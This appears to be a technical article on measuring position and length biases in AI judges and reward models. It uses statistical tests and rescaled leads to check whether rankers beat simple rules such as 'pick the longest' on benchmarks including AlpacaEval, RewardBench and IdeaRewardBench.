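| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 49.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 52.4% | 9.4% |
| Always first | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
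| Coin toss for each verdict | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

By the average, DeepSeek-Prover is slightly better than GPT-4o. By position-consistent accuracy, it is much worse.

When a paper gives only the two accuracies, $c$ is still at most the smaller one and at least their sum minus 100%. For RRM-7B on PPE-IFEval, position-consistent accuracy is therefore between 5.4% and 29.6%.

The chance level for these scores is 25%, as the last row of the table shows, because a judge that tosses a new coin for each verdict is right twice in a row only a quarter of the time. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most of their models perform at or below the random baseline. When the models compare two proofs directly, this is true if the baseline is 50%, which only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds, but not if it is 25%, which 17 of the 26 models exceed.

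Many judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a flip after swapping the answers isn't always caused by the order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical prompts ten times and found flip rates per item of 6.2% to 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Running the same order twice controls for this variation. Shaik and colleagues did this with four small open judges, set to give their most probable output each time. On 100 pairs, repeating the order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

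FormalRewardBench let its judges' outputs vary randomly, so some of the flips there must be noise. But noise should favor the first and second positions about equally. On 85.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-Prover was right only when the correct proof came first, and on 0.4% it was right only when the correct proof came second, so its flips are almost entirely due to position. For GPT-4o, the figures are 22.6% and 30.3%, not far from the 25% each that coin tosses would give.

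A judge can also be unstable without favouring either slot overall. In PRIMEAPE's swap test, Qwen3-32B chose the first slot both times in 4.9% of decisions and the second both times in 5.7%, so it had little average preference for either slot. Yet only 68.1% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The remaining fifth or so changed between a tie and a preference, and a count of slot choices would miss those changes.

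Position-consistent accuracy can't detect a rule like "pick the longest", which gives the same verdict in both orders. It also treats a judge that changes its verdict between two nearly equal answers the same as one that is wrong in both orders. Publishing both accuracies alongside it solves that problem. The swap test also doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a judge's internal activations during a single run, with modest to good results. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the predictor ranked them correctly 62% to 85% of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models.

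Scoring each answer separately avoids the order of answers, but a grading prompt may contain other lists. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges one text at a time with a list of five possible scores and their descriptions, and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Reordering the list changed the top-scoring candidate for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the strongly biased judges, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

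## How well do length rules score on real preference data?

On general preference data, a rule that always picks the longer answer usually scores between 55% and 65%. On benchmarks with deliberately constructed pairs, the scores are more extreme, and in several categories the shorter answer usually wins.

### The "longest" judge in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, released in 2023, is a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. To choose the judge, its developers measured how well candidates agreed with people on about 650 instructions, each with a pair of answers that four crowd workers had compared. One candidate was a rule called "longest", which always prefers the longer answer. The results are in the project's table of judges, which appears on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page.

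The length rule, which costs nothing to run, agreed with the majority of the workers 62.2% of the time. AlpacaEval's own GPT-4 judge reached 69.2%, another GPT-4 judge 66.9%, and ChatGPT 57.3%. Individual workers agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, averaged over all workers and instructions. That is 15.7 points better than a coin toss, compared with 12.2 for the length rule.

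The human figure is low because the workers often disagreed with each other. A judge that always agreed with the majority would score higher than a typical worker, so the figure isn't an upper limit, and GPT-4 exceeded it.

The rule does badly on a second measure in the same table. The developers ranked nine chatbots by how often each judge preferred their answers, then compared that ranking with the one from human choices. The rank correlation was 0.97 for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, 0.72 for ChatGPT and only 0.27 for "longest". ChatGPT matched fewer individual human choices than the rule but ranked the chatbots much better, probably because the rule's mistakes all favour the same wordy chatbots and so don't cancel out over hundreds of instructions. These correlations are rough, since they are based on only nine chatbots.

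When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the workers preferred it 64% of the time. The developers took the rule's high score as a sign that the workers were biased towards length, and they advised against judges that prefer the longer answer in more than about 70% of such pairs. The workers may well have been biased, but the score would be just as high if the longer answers were simply better. (AlpacaEval later added a length correction to its win rates.)

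### Reward models against the length rule

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same rule on three datasets that developers use to train reward models. WebGPT has human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has synthetic dialogues in which the worse reply came from a model told to be unhelpful.

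Always picking the longer answer scored 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Reward models trained on the same datasets scored 61.5%, 70% and 80%, which is 6 to 17 points higher. In PRIMEAPE, humans chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, which is within the range of the rule's scores on the other three datasets.

The trained reward models beat the rule, but they also relied heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and found 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The models' most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly cases in which relying on length had led them to the wrong answer.

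The researchers then removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the balanced data scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The smaller training set may explain some of that drop, but the result suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the balanced model still scored 73.1%. Its rewards still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, so balancing the labels had hardly changed its length bias.

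### Training with length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the benefit of training with a reward model comes from length, which a rule's score on labels can't show. So they replaced the reward model with a formula that reads nothing:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the length of answer $y$ in tokens and $L$ is a target length. The reward is 1 at the target and falls off evenly on both sides. The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens earned 0.64 and one of 200 tokens earned 0.72. The targets for Stack and RLCD were 250 and 120. The researchers chose these targets to allow longer answers without letting length grow out of control.

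The rest of the procedure was standard. They started with Llama-7B models already fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions, then trained them using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset.

The researchers added two controls. In one, they removed the penalty for drifting. In the other, they skipped training and took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table gives each version's win rate against the starting model and its average answer length in tokens.

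| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without the drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a trained reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between the two could be due to chance. On WebGPT, the formula reproduced most of the measured gain from training even though the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the labelled pairs.

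The simulated annotators may favor long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but the controls show that this can't fully explain the gain from length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD. On those datasets, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from length-only training but won much less often. Removing the drift penalty also made answers longer and less successful. The researchers hypothesize that a model can most easily reach a target length by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages this, so the model learns to add description instead. If so, length-only training improved the content as a side effect. On Stack, however, the longest of eight did nearly as well as everything else, so the annotators' preference for length could account for most of the gain there.

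A separate analysis examined why the reward model's scores rose after ordinary PPO. The researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Gains within these groups accounted for only 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from longer answers.

These were small models from 2023, and we can't infer from the experiment how much today's reward models depend on length. The experiment is still useful as a control. If training on a formula gives the same win rate as training on a reward model, the win rate is poor evidence that the reward model has learned anything beyond the formula.

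### RewardBench and its short answers

Lambert and colleagues cite these findings and designed RewardBench so that chosen answers would be about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. One subset, for example, pairs answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B with answers of the same average length from a weaker model. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on it, which suggests that they relied on more than length. The paper charts the average lengths for every subset, but its leaderboard includes only a random baseline, not a length rule.

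*Foundational Autoraters* (2024), which introduced a family of AI judges called FLAMe, supplied the missing numbers by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one. The table below lists its figures with the earlier ones. The "shortest" score is 100% minus the "longest" score, which assumes that no two answers tie in length. For comparison, the last column gives scores for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, and Starling-RM-34B, which led RewardBench's first leaderboard.

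| Data | Longest | Shortest | Model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's human choices | 62.2% | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 44.3% | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 40.4% | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 36.9% | 80% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 79.1% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench, Math | 6.5% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| RewardBench, Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
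| RewardBench, Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% | 89.9% |

In the Chat category, the chosen answer is longer in almost four out of five pairs, which doesn't fit the stated design. Many of these pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the strong models of the time tended to write more.

In mathematics, by contrast, the chosen answer is nearly always the shorter one. The chosen answers are reference solutions, which tend to be terse, while the faulty ones come from a version of GPT-4, which spells out its steps as chatbots do. Always picking the shorter answer would have come third among the 31 models that Lambert and colleagues tested on this subset. Eleven of those models scored below 50%. A preference for long answers would produce such scores, but so would a preference for the style of chatbots.

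Chat Hard contains trick pairs, many of them from LLMBar, a dataset built to fool AI judges with answers that look good but don't do what the prompt asked. The shortest-answer rule scores 70.4% on Chat Hard, while the top twenty models on the first leaderboard scored at most 69.8%. Extra length was probably part of what made the rejected answers look good. So the category penalises rankers that favour long answers, as intended, but it also rewards rankers that favour short ones regardless of quality.

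For code, 64.3% is an upper estimate. A bug can be a single wrong character, so some pairs may be equally long. Giving half credit for those ties would lower the score a little.

Safety looks close to balanced, probably because its score averages two opposite length effects. The right answer is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs, and a helpful reply to a harmless question that sounds dangerous in the other 250. Refusals are usually short, so "Shortest" should do well on the first group and badly on the second. Separate scores for the two groups would be more informative than the published one.

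*Foundational Autoraters* points out that a submission could exploit this by choosing long or short answers according to the type of prompt. Based on its figures, we estimate that picking the longest answer in Chat and the shortest everywhere else would score 79.1% on Chat, 70.4% on Chat Hard, 58.1% on Safety and 78.9% on Reasoning, where mathematics and code count equally. The average is 71.6%. Starling-RM-34B averaged about 84% on these four sections, but roughly a third of the top twenty models scored below the rule. Knowing which direction to use requires looking at the labels, though a few examples would be enough for mathematics. Later reward models score much higher than the rule, with several now above 90% on RewardBench overall.

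### Newer benchmarks mostly report averages

Malik and colleagues drew most of RewardBench 2's prompts from real conversations and changed how the answers are made. In mathematics, the right and wrong answers now both come from language models, which removes the contrast between terse reference solutions and wordy chatbot answers. Length may still give away the answer to safety items, which each combine one refusal with three answers that comply. In the paper's example, about building a homemade tattoo gun, the chosen answer is a brief refusal and the rejected ones are step-by-step guides. If most items are like this, picking the shortest answer would score far above the 25% chance level. But refusals can also be long, for instance when they explain the risks and suggest alternatives, so the rule would need to be tested. The paper's main results don't include a length rule.

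*Long-form RewardBench* gives average lengths in tokens for each subset:

| Subset | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

The paper argues that this need not be a bias towards verbosity, because a long-form answer should be detailed and a longer one often contains more useful information. That's reasonable, but a length baseline measures how often the longest answer is the chosen one, whatever the reason. Average lengths don't show this, and they may understate how well length predicts the chosen answer. The longest rejected answer in Writing has 32,692 tokens, against 10,631 for the longest chosen one, and a few answers that long raise the average for rejected answers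 without affecting many items. In every subset except Reasoning, the rule is also right only when the chosen answer is longer than all three others. The paper's results table doesn't include the rule.

Two benchmarks for models that interpret images or video cite answer lengths as evidence that their labels are free of bias. In *VideoRewardBench* (2025), which has 1,563 pairs, the chosen answers average 102.9 words and the rejected ones 104.6. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), which has 1,250 pairs about images, plots the differences in word count, which form a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Neither length analysis includes a length rule's score.

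Similar average lengths are, on their own, weak evidence that length doesn't give the answer away. If the chosen answer is 10 words longer in nine pairs and 90 words shorter in the tenth, the averages are identical, yet "pick the longest" scores 90%. A distribution of length differences that is symmetrical around zero is better evidence, because about as many chosen answers are longer as are shorter.

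Even then, the way of measuring the length difference matters. *VideoRewardBench* divides the difference by the length of the chosen answer, so a rejected answer that is twice as long counts as +100%, but one that is half as long counts as only −50%. One pair of the first kind and two of the second average to zero, although the chosen answer is longer in two of the three. A curve for the whole benchmark can also hide opposite length cues in different categories. The simple count that *Foundational Autoraters* made for each category of RewardBench avoids all of these problems.

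RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and *Long-form RewardBench* leave the length rule out of their main results, and the two visual benchmarks leave it out of their length analyses. *IdeaReward* is an exception because it tried a word-count rule on each of its subsets.

### A judge in 2026

GPT-5.2 preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of 149,290 pairwise comparisons in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. To study whose preferences AI should learn, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings from differently chosen groups of people. GPT-5.2 then ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons.

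This figure describes GPT-5.2's choices and can't be compared directly with the scores in the table above, because the questions had no reference labels. It suggests a weaker preference for longer answers than the 64.9% average for the judges in PRIMEAPE, but differences between the tasks could explain the gap. GPT-5.2 was judging answers against specific written principles, and the five models were closely related, so their answers may have been similar in length. The same 30,000 or so pairs of answers recur five times, so the number of comparisons overstates the amount of evidence, but 3.7 points above chance is still too much to be luck.

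The judge picks the longer answer in 53.7% of cases, which Sana and colleagues call a mild preference that doesn't explain their main ranking. They must be right about the larger gaps. The model trained on a demographically balanced panel beat the one trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the judge's preference for length could not produce that lead alone. But another model, trained on all raters with weights to make them more representative, beat the unweighted version only 52.0% of the time. If its answers were longer in about 77% of the comparisons, the judge's average preference for length would be enough to produce that result. Comparing the lengths of the two models' answers would show whether length could explain it.

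## How large must the lead over a simple rule be?

There doesn't seem to be an agreed minimum lead. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends "statistically robust" baselines but doesn't cover how to interpret results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

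Researchers who need a cut-off tend to pick their own. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited the items of five safety benchmarks and measured how far the scores moved, using 0.02 as one of their cut-offs. They acknowledge that with 200 items, two standard errors are about 0.07, so a movement of 0.02 could easily be noise.

A margin is more convincing if the researchers fix it before they see any results. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) did this for programs that generate synthetic data tables. Its main hypothesis would have failed if a deep-learning model had beaten the best simple baseline by more than the standard deviation of the pair on at least five of eight small datasets. A model won by that margin on none of the eight datasets with 200 rows, and on one with 500.

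No single threshold in percentage points could suit every benchmark, because a four-point lead may be due to chance on 100 items but reliable on 5,000.

### The standard error of a score

If a ranker or a rule is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score with a true value of 50% lands within two standard errors of 50% about 95% of the time. The standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 items and 0.7 percentage points on 5,000. Half credit for ties makes it slightly smaller.

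A rule like "pick the longest" gets the same score every time it is run on a particular file, so the score describes that file exactly. But evaluators usually want to know whether length would also predict the labels in new items built the same way, and for that the score is only an estimate, with some error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen set.

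The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent, and they often aren't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Response ranking has the same problem when several pairs come from one prompt. Four answers make six pairs, and a rule that misplaces one answer will usually get several of those pairs wrong. For a rule that orders four answers at random, the true standard error is about 20% larger than the formula gives for six independent pairs.

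*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

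### Comparing the ranker and the rule on the same items

Comparing a ranker with a rule requires knowing how often each is right where the other is wrong, which two separate error bars don't show.

Suppose "pick the longest" scores 62% on a benchmark of 500 pairs, and two rankers, P and Q, both score 66%. Each ranker is right on 20 more pairs than the rule.

| | Ranker P | Ranker Q |
|---|---|---|
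| Both ranker and rule right | 290 | 220 |
| Only the ranker right | 40 | 110 |
| Only the rule right | 20 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 80 |

McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which both are right or both are wrong, since these can't tell the two apart. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the ranker gets right and $c$ the number that only the rule gets right. If the two were equally good, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, and

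$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For P it is 400/60 = 6.7, which would happen by luck about once in a hundred times. For Q it is 400/200 = 2.0, which would happen about once in six. When $b+c$ is below 25, this approximation is poor. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written text, switches at that point to an exact calculation based on coin tosses.

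So the same four-point lead is significant for P but not for Q. The table below gives the smallest lead that is significant at the 5% level. This minimum depends on the number of items and on how often exactly one of the two is right, which is 12% of pairs for P and 40% for Q.

| Items | Exactly one right on 12% | Exactly one right on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 500 | 3.0 points | 5.5 points |
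| 1,580 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

These are minimum *observed* leads. A ranker whose true lead equals the minimum will pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its true lead must be about 1.4 times the minimum. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) plots this chance against the size of the test set, the expected lead, and the share of items on which the two models have the same outcome.

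Small leads take many more items to confirm, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines tests of whether compressed models are as good as the originals, reports that the knowledge test MMLU requires a median of 962 items for a margin of three points and 8,656 for a margin of one point. Analysing the same evaluations without pairing the results by item made them roughly half as precise.

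The paired bootstrap is another way to estimate the error in the lead. The evaluator draws 500 pairs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats and keeping the ranker's and the rule's results on each pair together, then calculates the lead on this new set. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the leads form a 95% confidence interval. The interval runs from about 1 to 7 points for P and from about −1.5 to 9.5 for Q.

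In a bootstrap, resampling the two sets of results separately would break the pairing between them and make the interval too wide. Li and colleagues list this among the errors they found in their own code. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain accuracy because a formula for paired differences can replace it. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores, such as a weighted average of subsets. An evaluator with several pairs per prompt should resample whole prompts.

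Because these comparisons are paired, error bars next to each model on a leaderboard can't settle them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about comparisons between models, and it applies to comparisons with a rule too. A benchmark's builders would have to publish the rule's result on every item, which takes almost no space.

### Choosing the strongest rule

If an evaluator tries many rules, the ranker should be required to beat the best one. But luck inflates the best of many scores, as the example of twenty useless rules showed. The inflated score is unfair to the ranker and can make a sound benchmark look faulty.

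The simplest remedy is to choose the rule (and its direction, longest or shortest) on one half of the benchmark and measure it on the other. Measuring on half the items makes the standard error 1.4 times as large. An evaluator who needs all the items can instead set a stricter significance threshold for each test. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), which compares ways of detecting distorted thinking in text, ran three McNemar tests and divided the 5% threshold by three (the Bonferroni correction).

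Separate test data is still needed when a margin is required. *TAME* (2026) studied a program that repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps the edits that seem to help. With small samples and no margin, the program accepted about 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no gain on separate test data. Requiring a lead of one standard error cut the number of accepted edits to a third with almost no loss in the final result. Requiring two standard errors lowered the result by 2 points. But the scores reported for the chosen prompts were still 0.9 to 1.7 points above their test scores, and the runs without a margin did not have the largest gap.

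### A worked case: IdeaRewardBench

*IdeaReward* is a good test of these methods because it publishes both the scores of simple rules and a reassuring interpretation of them. Its benchmark is called IdeaRewardBench. The researchers also trained two reward models, both called IdeaReward, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, and compared them with 23 existing evaluators: eight general reward models, five AI judges with a plain prompt, and ten systems specialised in judging research.

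A language model extracted each idea from a paper as a short, anonymous card containing a research question, a method and a plan for experiments. In the peer-review pairs, the same conference accepted one paper and rejected the other, and their average review scores differed by at least half a point. In the citation pairs, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other after the adjustment for age.

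The next table compares the rules' scores with chance and with the evaluators' scores. The paper does not report the standard errors. Where a rule scored below chance, the table uses its reverse, so "more comparison methods", which scored 44.0% on the citation pairs, becomes "fewer comparison methods", with 56.0%.

| Items | Rule | Score | Standard errors above chance | Evaluators beaten, of 23 | Best of the 23 | IdeaReward-Qwen |
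|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 peer-review pairs | More words | 50.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| 1,580 peer-review pairs | More comparison methods | 57.0% | 5.6 | 15 | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| 827 citation pairs | Fewer comparison methods | 56.0% | 3.5 | 17 | 60.6% | 72.4% |
| 264 sets of four, finding the most cited | More datasets | 35.0% | 3.8 | 23 | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| 264 sets of four, ordering all by citations | Fewer comparison methods | 59.0% | 6.0 | 23 | 56.6% | 63.5% |

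The researchers call length "close to random", and the standard errors support this. On the peer-review pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so length's score of 50.1% is indistinguishable from chance. In all of the paper's results, length scores less than two standard errors from chance.

The phrase is wrong for the two counts. The paper has 21 scores for simple rules (three rules, seven measures each), so one could easily be two standard errors from chance by luck. A Bonferroni correction for 21 tests raises the threshold to about three standard errors. Eight scores meet it, and all eight belong to the counts. If Messing's finding applied here at its worst and the true standard errors were 2.5 times as large, the 57.0% score would still be just over two standard errors above chance, but most of the others would not.

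The rules also work in the same direction on what look like separate items. The benchmark's total number of ideas matches the number expected if every idea appeared only once, so the pairs and the sets of four probably share no papers. Someone could have chosen "fewer comparison methods" using only the citation pairs and then tested it on the sets of four, where it orders the ideas better than any of the 23 evaluators. "More datasets" also scores above chance on the citation pairs (54.0%) and reaches 35.0% on the sets of four.

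The word-counting script scores 35.0% against GPT-5.5's 34.1%, a negligible lead of about two sets out of 264. On the peer-review pairs, where there is more data, the strongest AI judge (Qwen3.8-27B, at 62.8%) beats the script by 5.8 points, so these results don't show that counting words works as well as the best AI judges.

The paper doesn't report how often each evaluator and the count were right on the same pairs, so its tables aren't enough to run McNemar's test. But the scores limit how much the two can disagree. IdeaReward-Qwen scores 67.8% on the peer-review pairs and the count scores 57.0%, so the model alone is right on at most 43.0% of pairs and the count alone on at most 32.2%. Even in that worst case, the model's lead is about five standard errors. Qwen3.8-27B's lead is also significant in the worst case, at 2.6 standard errors. GPT-5.5 scores 58.0%, and its one-point lead would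 be significant only if exactly one of the two were right on no more than about 65 of the 1,580 pairs, which is hard to believe.

On the sets of four, IdeaReward-Qwen leads the "more datasets" rule by 6.5 points, or 17 sets. That lead is between 1.2 and 4.1 standard errors, depending on how many of the same sets both get right. Narrowing that range requires the item-level results.

So the researchers' narrower conclusion, that these cues don't account for their models' performance, holds up well on the pairs, but their description of the cues does not. This matters most for the other evaluators, whose scores the paper compares with a random baseline of 50%. AI Scientist scores 56.5% on the peer-review pairs, which looks like modest skill against that baseline but is slightly lower than the score from counting comparison methods.

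That count is less clearly a shortcut than length would be, because a proposal that names more comparison methods may have a better plan for its experiments, and reviewers may reward it for that. The reversal on citations is harder to explain this way. Perhaps papers that introduce a new dataset or training recipe attract many citations and have fewer rival methods to list, but the published results can't confirm this.

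### The same lead can come from opposite habits

A significant lead shows that the ranker is not *identical* to the rule. It doesn't show that the ranker avoids the rule's mistakes. To see why, divide the items into those the rule gets right and those it gets wrong. Let $h$ be the rule's accuracy, $a_1$ the ranker's accuracy on the items the rule gets right, and $a_0$ its accuracy on the items the rule gets wrong. The ranker's overall accuracy is

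$$A = h\,a_1 + (1-h)\,a_0$$

Suppose the longest-answer rule scores 62% and the ranker 70%, which is close to what the rule and the GPT-4 judge scored in AlpacaEval. Solving for $a_0$ gives

$$a_0 = \frac{0.70 - 0.62\,a_1}{0.38}$$

and very different rankers fit.

| Habit of the ranker | Right when the longer answer is better ($a_1$) | Right when the shorter answer is better ($a_0$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
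| Nearly always picks the longer answer | 100% | 21% | 70% |
| Equally accurate on both | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Leans towards the shorter answer | 52% | 100% | 70% |

The first ranker follows length in all pairs except about a fifth of those where length is misleading. The overall score doesn't distinguish it from the second ranker, so an evaluator has to report $a_0$. Pairs of equal-length answers belong to neither group and need to be reported separately.

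McNemar's test is misleading when read as a measure of independence from the rule. Ranker P, which has the significant lead, is right on only 40 of the 190 pairs that the rule gets wrong, so its $a_0$ is 21%, compared with 58% for Ranker Q. P's lead is significant because P and the rule disagree on so few pairs.

Real reward models differ in the same way. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports both accuracies, measured on about 5,000 test pairs, for two models trained on the same preference data. One is an ordinary reward model built on Gemma2-9B, and the other had extra training to make its rewards unrelated to length.

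| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Trained against length bias | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The rule scores about 58% on these pairs, so the ordinary model's lead is eight points. With that many pairs, such a lead is far beyond chance. Yet where the shorter answer is better, the model does slightly worse than a coin. The second model's overall score is only 0.9 points higher, and a reader who saw just the first column would have no reason to prefer it. (The two subsets don't quite average to the overall scores, probably because of pairs with equal lengths.)

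The accuracy $a_0$ has a larger standard error than the overall accuracy because it counts only the pairs the rule gets wrong, and a stronger rule leaves fewer of them. If the rule scores 62% on 1,000 pairs, 380 are left. An $a_0$ of 53% would then be within chance variation of 50%, and the ranker would need about 55% before an evaluator could say that it does better than guessing on those pairs.

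### The 60 machine-written winners

*IdeaReward* doesn't report $a_0$ for its counts. The overall scores only show that IdeaReward-Qwen is right on somewhere between 25% and 100% of the peer-review pairs that the "more comparison methods" rule gets wrong.

The citation pairs narrow this down a little. On these pairs, "more comparison methods" scores only 44.0% while the model scores 72.4%, so by the formula, the model is right on at least 51% of the pairs where that rule is wrong. The model also scores each card separately, from input that doesn't show whether reviewers or citations decided the label. A fixed preference for more comparison methods would help it on one kind of pair and hurt it on the other, yet it does well on both. It might still distinguish the two kinds of paper by topic or wording and score them differently, since its training data included both.

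The researchers did measure something very like $a_0$ for a different cue, whether a human or a machine wrote the idea. In part of their training data, ideas from human papers count as better than machine-written ones, and the two IdeaReward models score 100% and 98% on 50 test pairs that each have one human and one machine-written idea. A model that had only learned to recognise human writing could have scored about as well.

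One test of whether the IdeaReward models simply prefer human-written ideas uses 60 pairs in which the machine-written idea is always better. The human ideas are weak ones, taken from papers with no citations or very poor reviews. Language models proposed ideas for the same research questions, and the chosen ones were checked by hand to confirm that they were stronger. The rule "prefer the human" scores 0% on these pairs, so they measure a model's accuracy where the rule is wrong. IdeaReward-Llama scored 71.6% and IdeaReward-Qwen 76.7%.

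With 60 pairs, the standard error at chance is about 6.5 points, so both results are well above 50% and rule out a model that only detects authorship. The 95% interval for IdeaReward-Qwen is wide, from about 65% to 86%. Its drop from 98% on the other pairs could mean that it relies partly on authorship, or that these pairs are harder. The researchers also deliberately chose weak human ideas, which should make the difference in quality easier to see than in an ordinary pair. The test covers only authorship, so a model that counts comparison methods would still pass if the machine-written winners name more of them.

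### Rescaling the lead

A lead of eight points means more when the rule scores 90% than when it scores 55%, because there is less room above the rule. Dividing the lead by that room gives a rescaled lead:

$$L = \frac{A-h}{1-h}$$

Dividing the ranker's lead over the rule by the largest possible lead gives a score that is 0 when the ranker only matches the rule and 1 when the ranker is perfect. If the rule's accuracy is 62% and the ranker's is 70%, the lead is 0.08 out of a possible 0.38, so the score is 0.08/0.38, or 21%.

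That is the same 21% as the lowest possible $a_0$ in the earlier example, and the match is no accident. Substituting the formula for $A$ gives

$$L = a_0 - \frac{h}{1-h}\,(1-a_1)$$

The second term is never negative, so the rescaled lead $L$ is at most $a_0$, and the two are equal only when the ranker gets right everything the rule gets right. An evaluator with only the two overall scores can therefore use $L$ as a lower bound on $a_0$, though the bound can be very loose. For the two Gemma reward models, $L$ is about 20% and 22%, while their actual accuracies where the shorter answer is better are 47.6% and 66.4%.

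*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses a related ratio that starts from a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the most common class. It divides the simple method's lead over the trivial one by the deep-learning model's lead over the trivial one. With random picking as the trivial predictor for pairs, this becomes

$$S = \frac{h - 0.5}{A - 0.5}$$

which is the share of the ranker's lead over chance that the rule matches. These are the two ratios on IdeaRewardBench's peer-review pairs, with "more comparison methods" as the rule:

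| Ranker | Accuracy | Rescaled lead $L$ | Share matched by the rule $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 2% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 13% | 55% |
| IdeaReward-Qwen | 67.8% | 25% | 39% |

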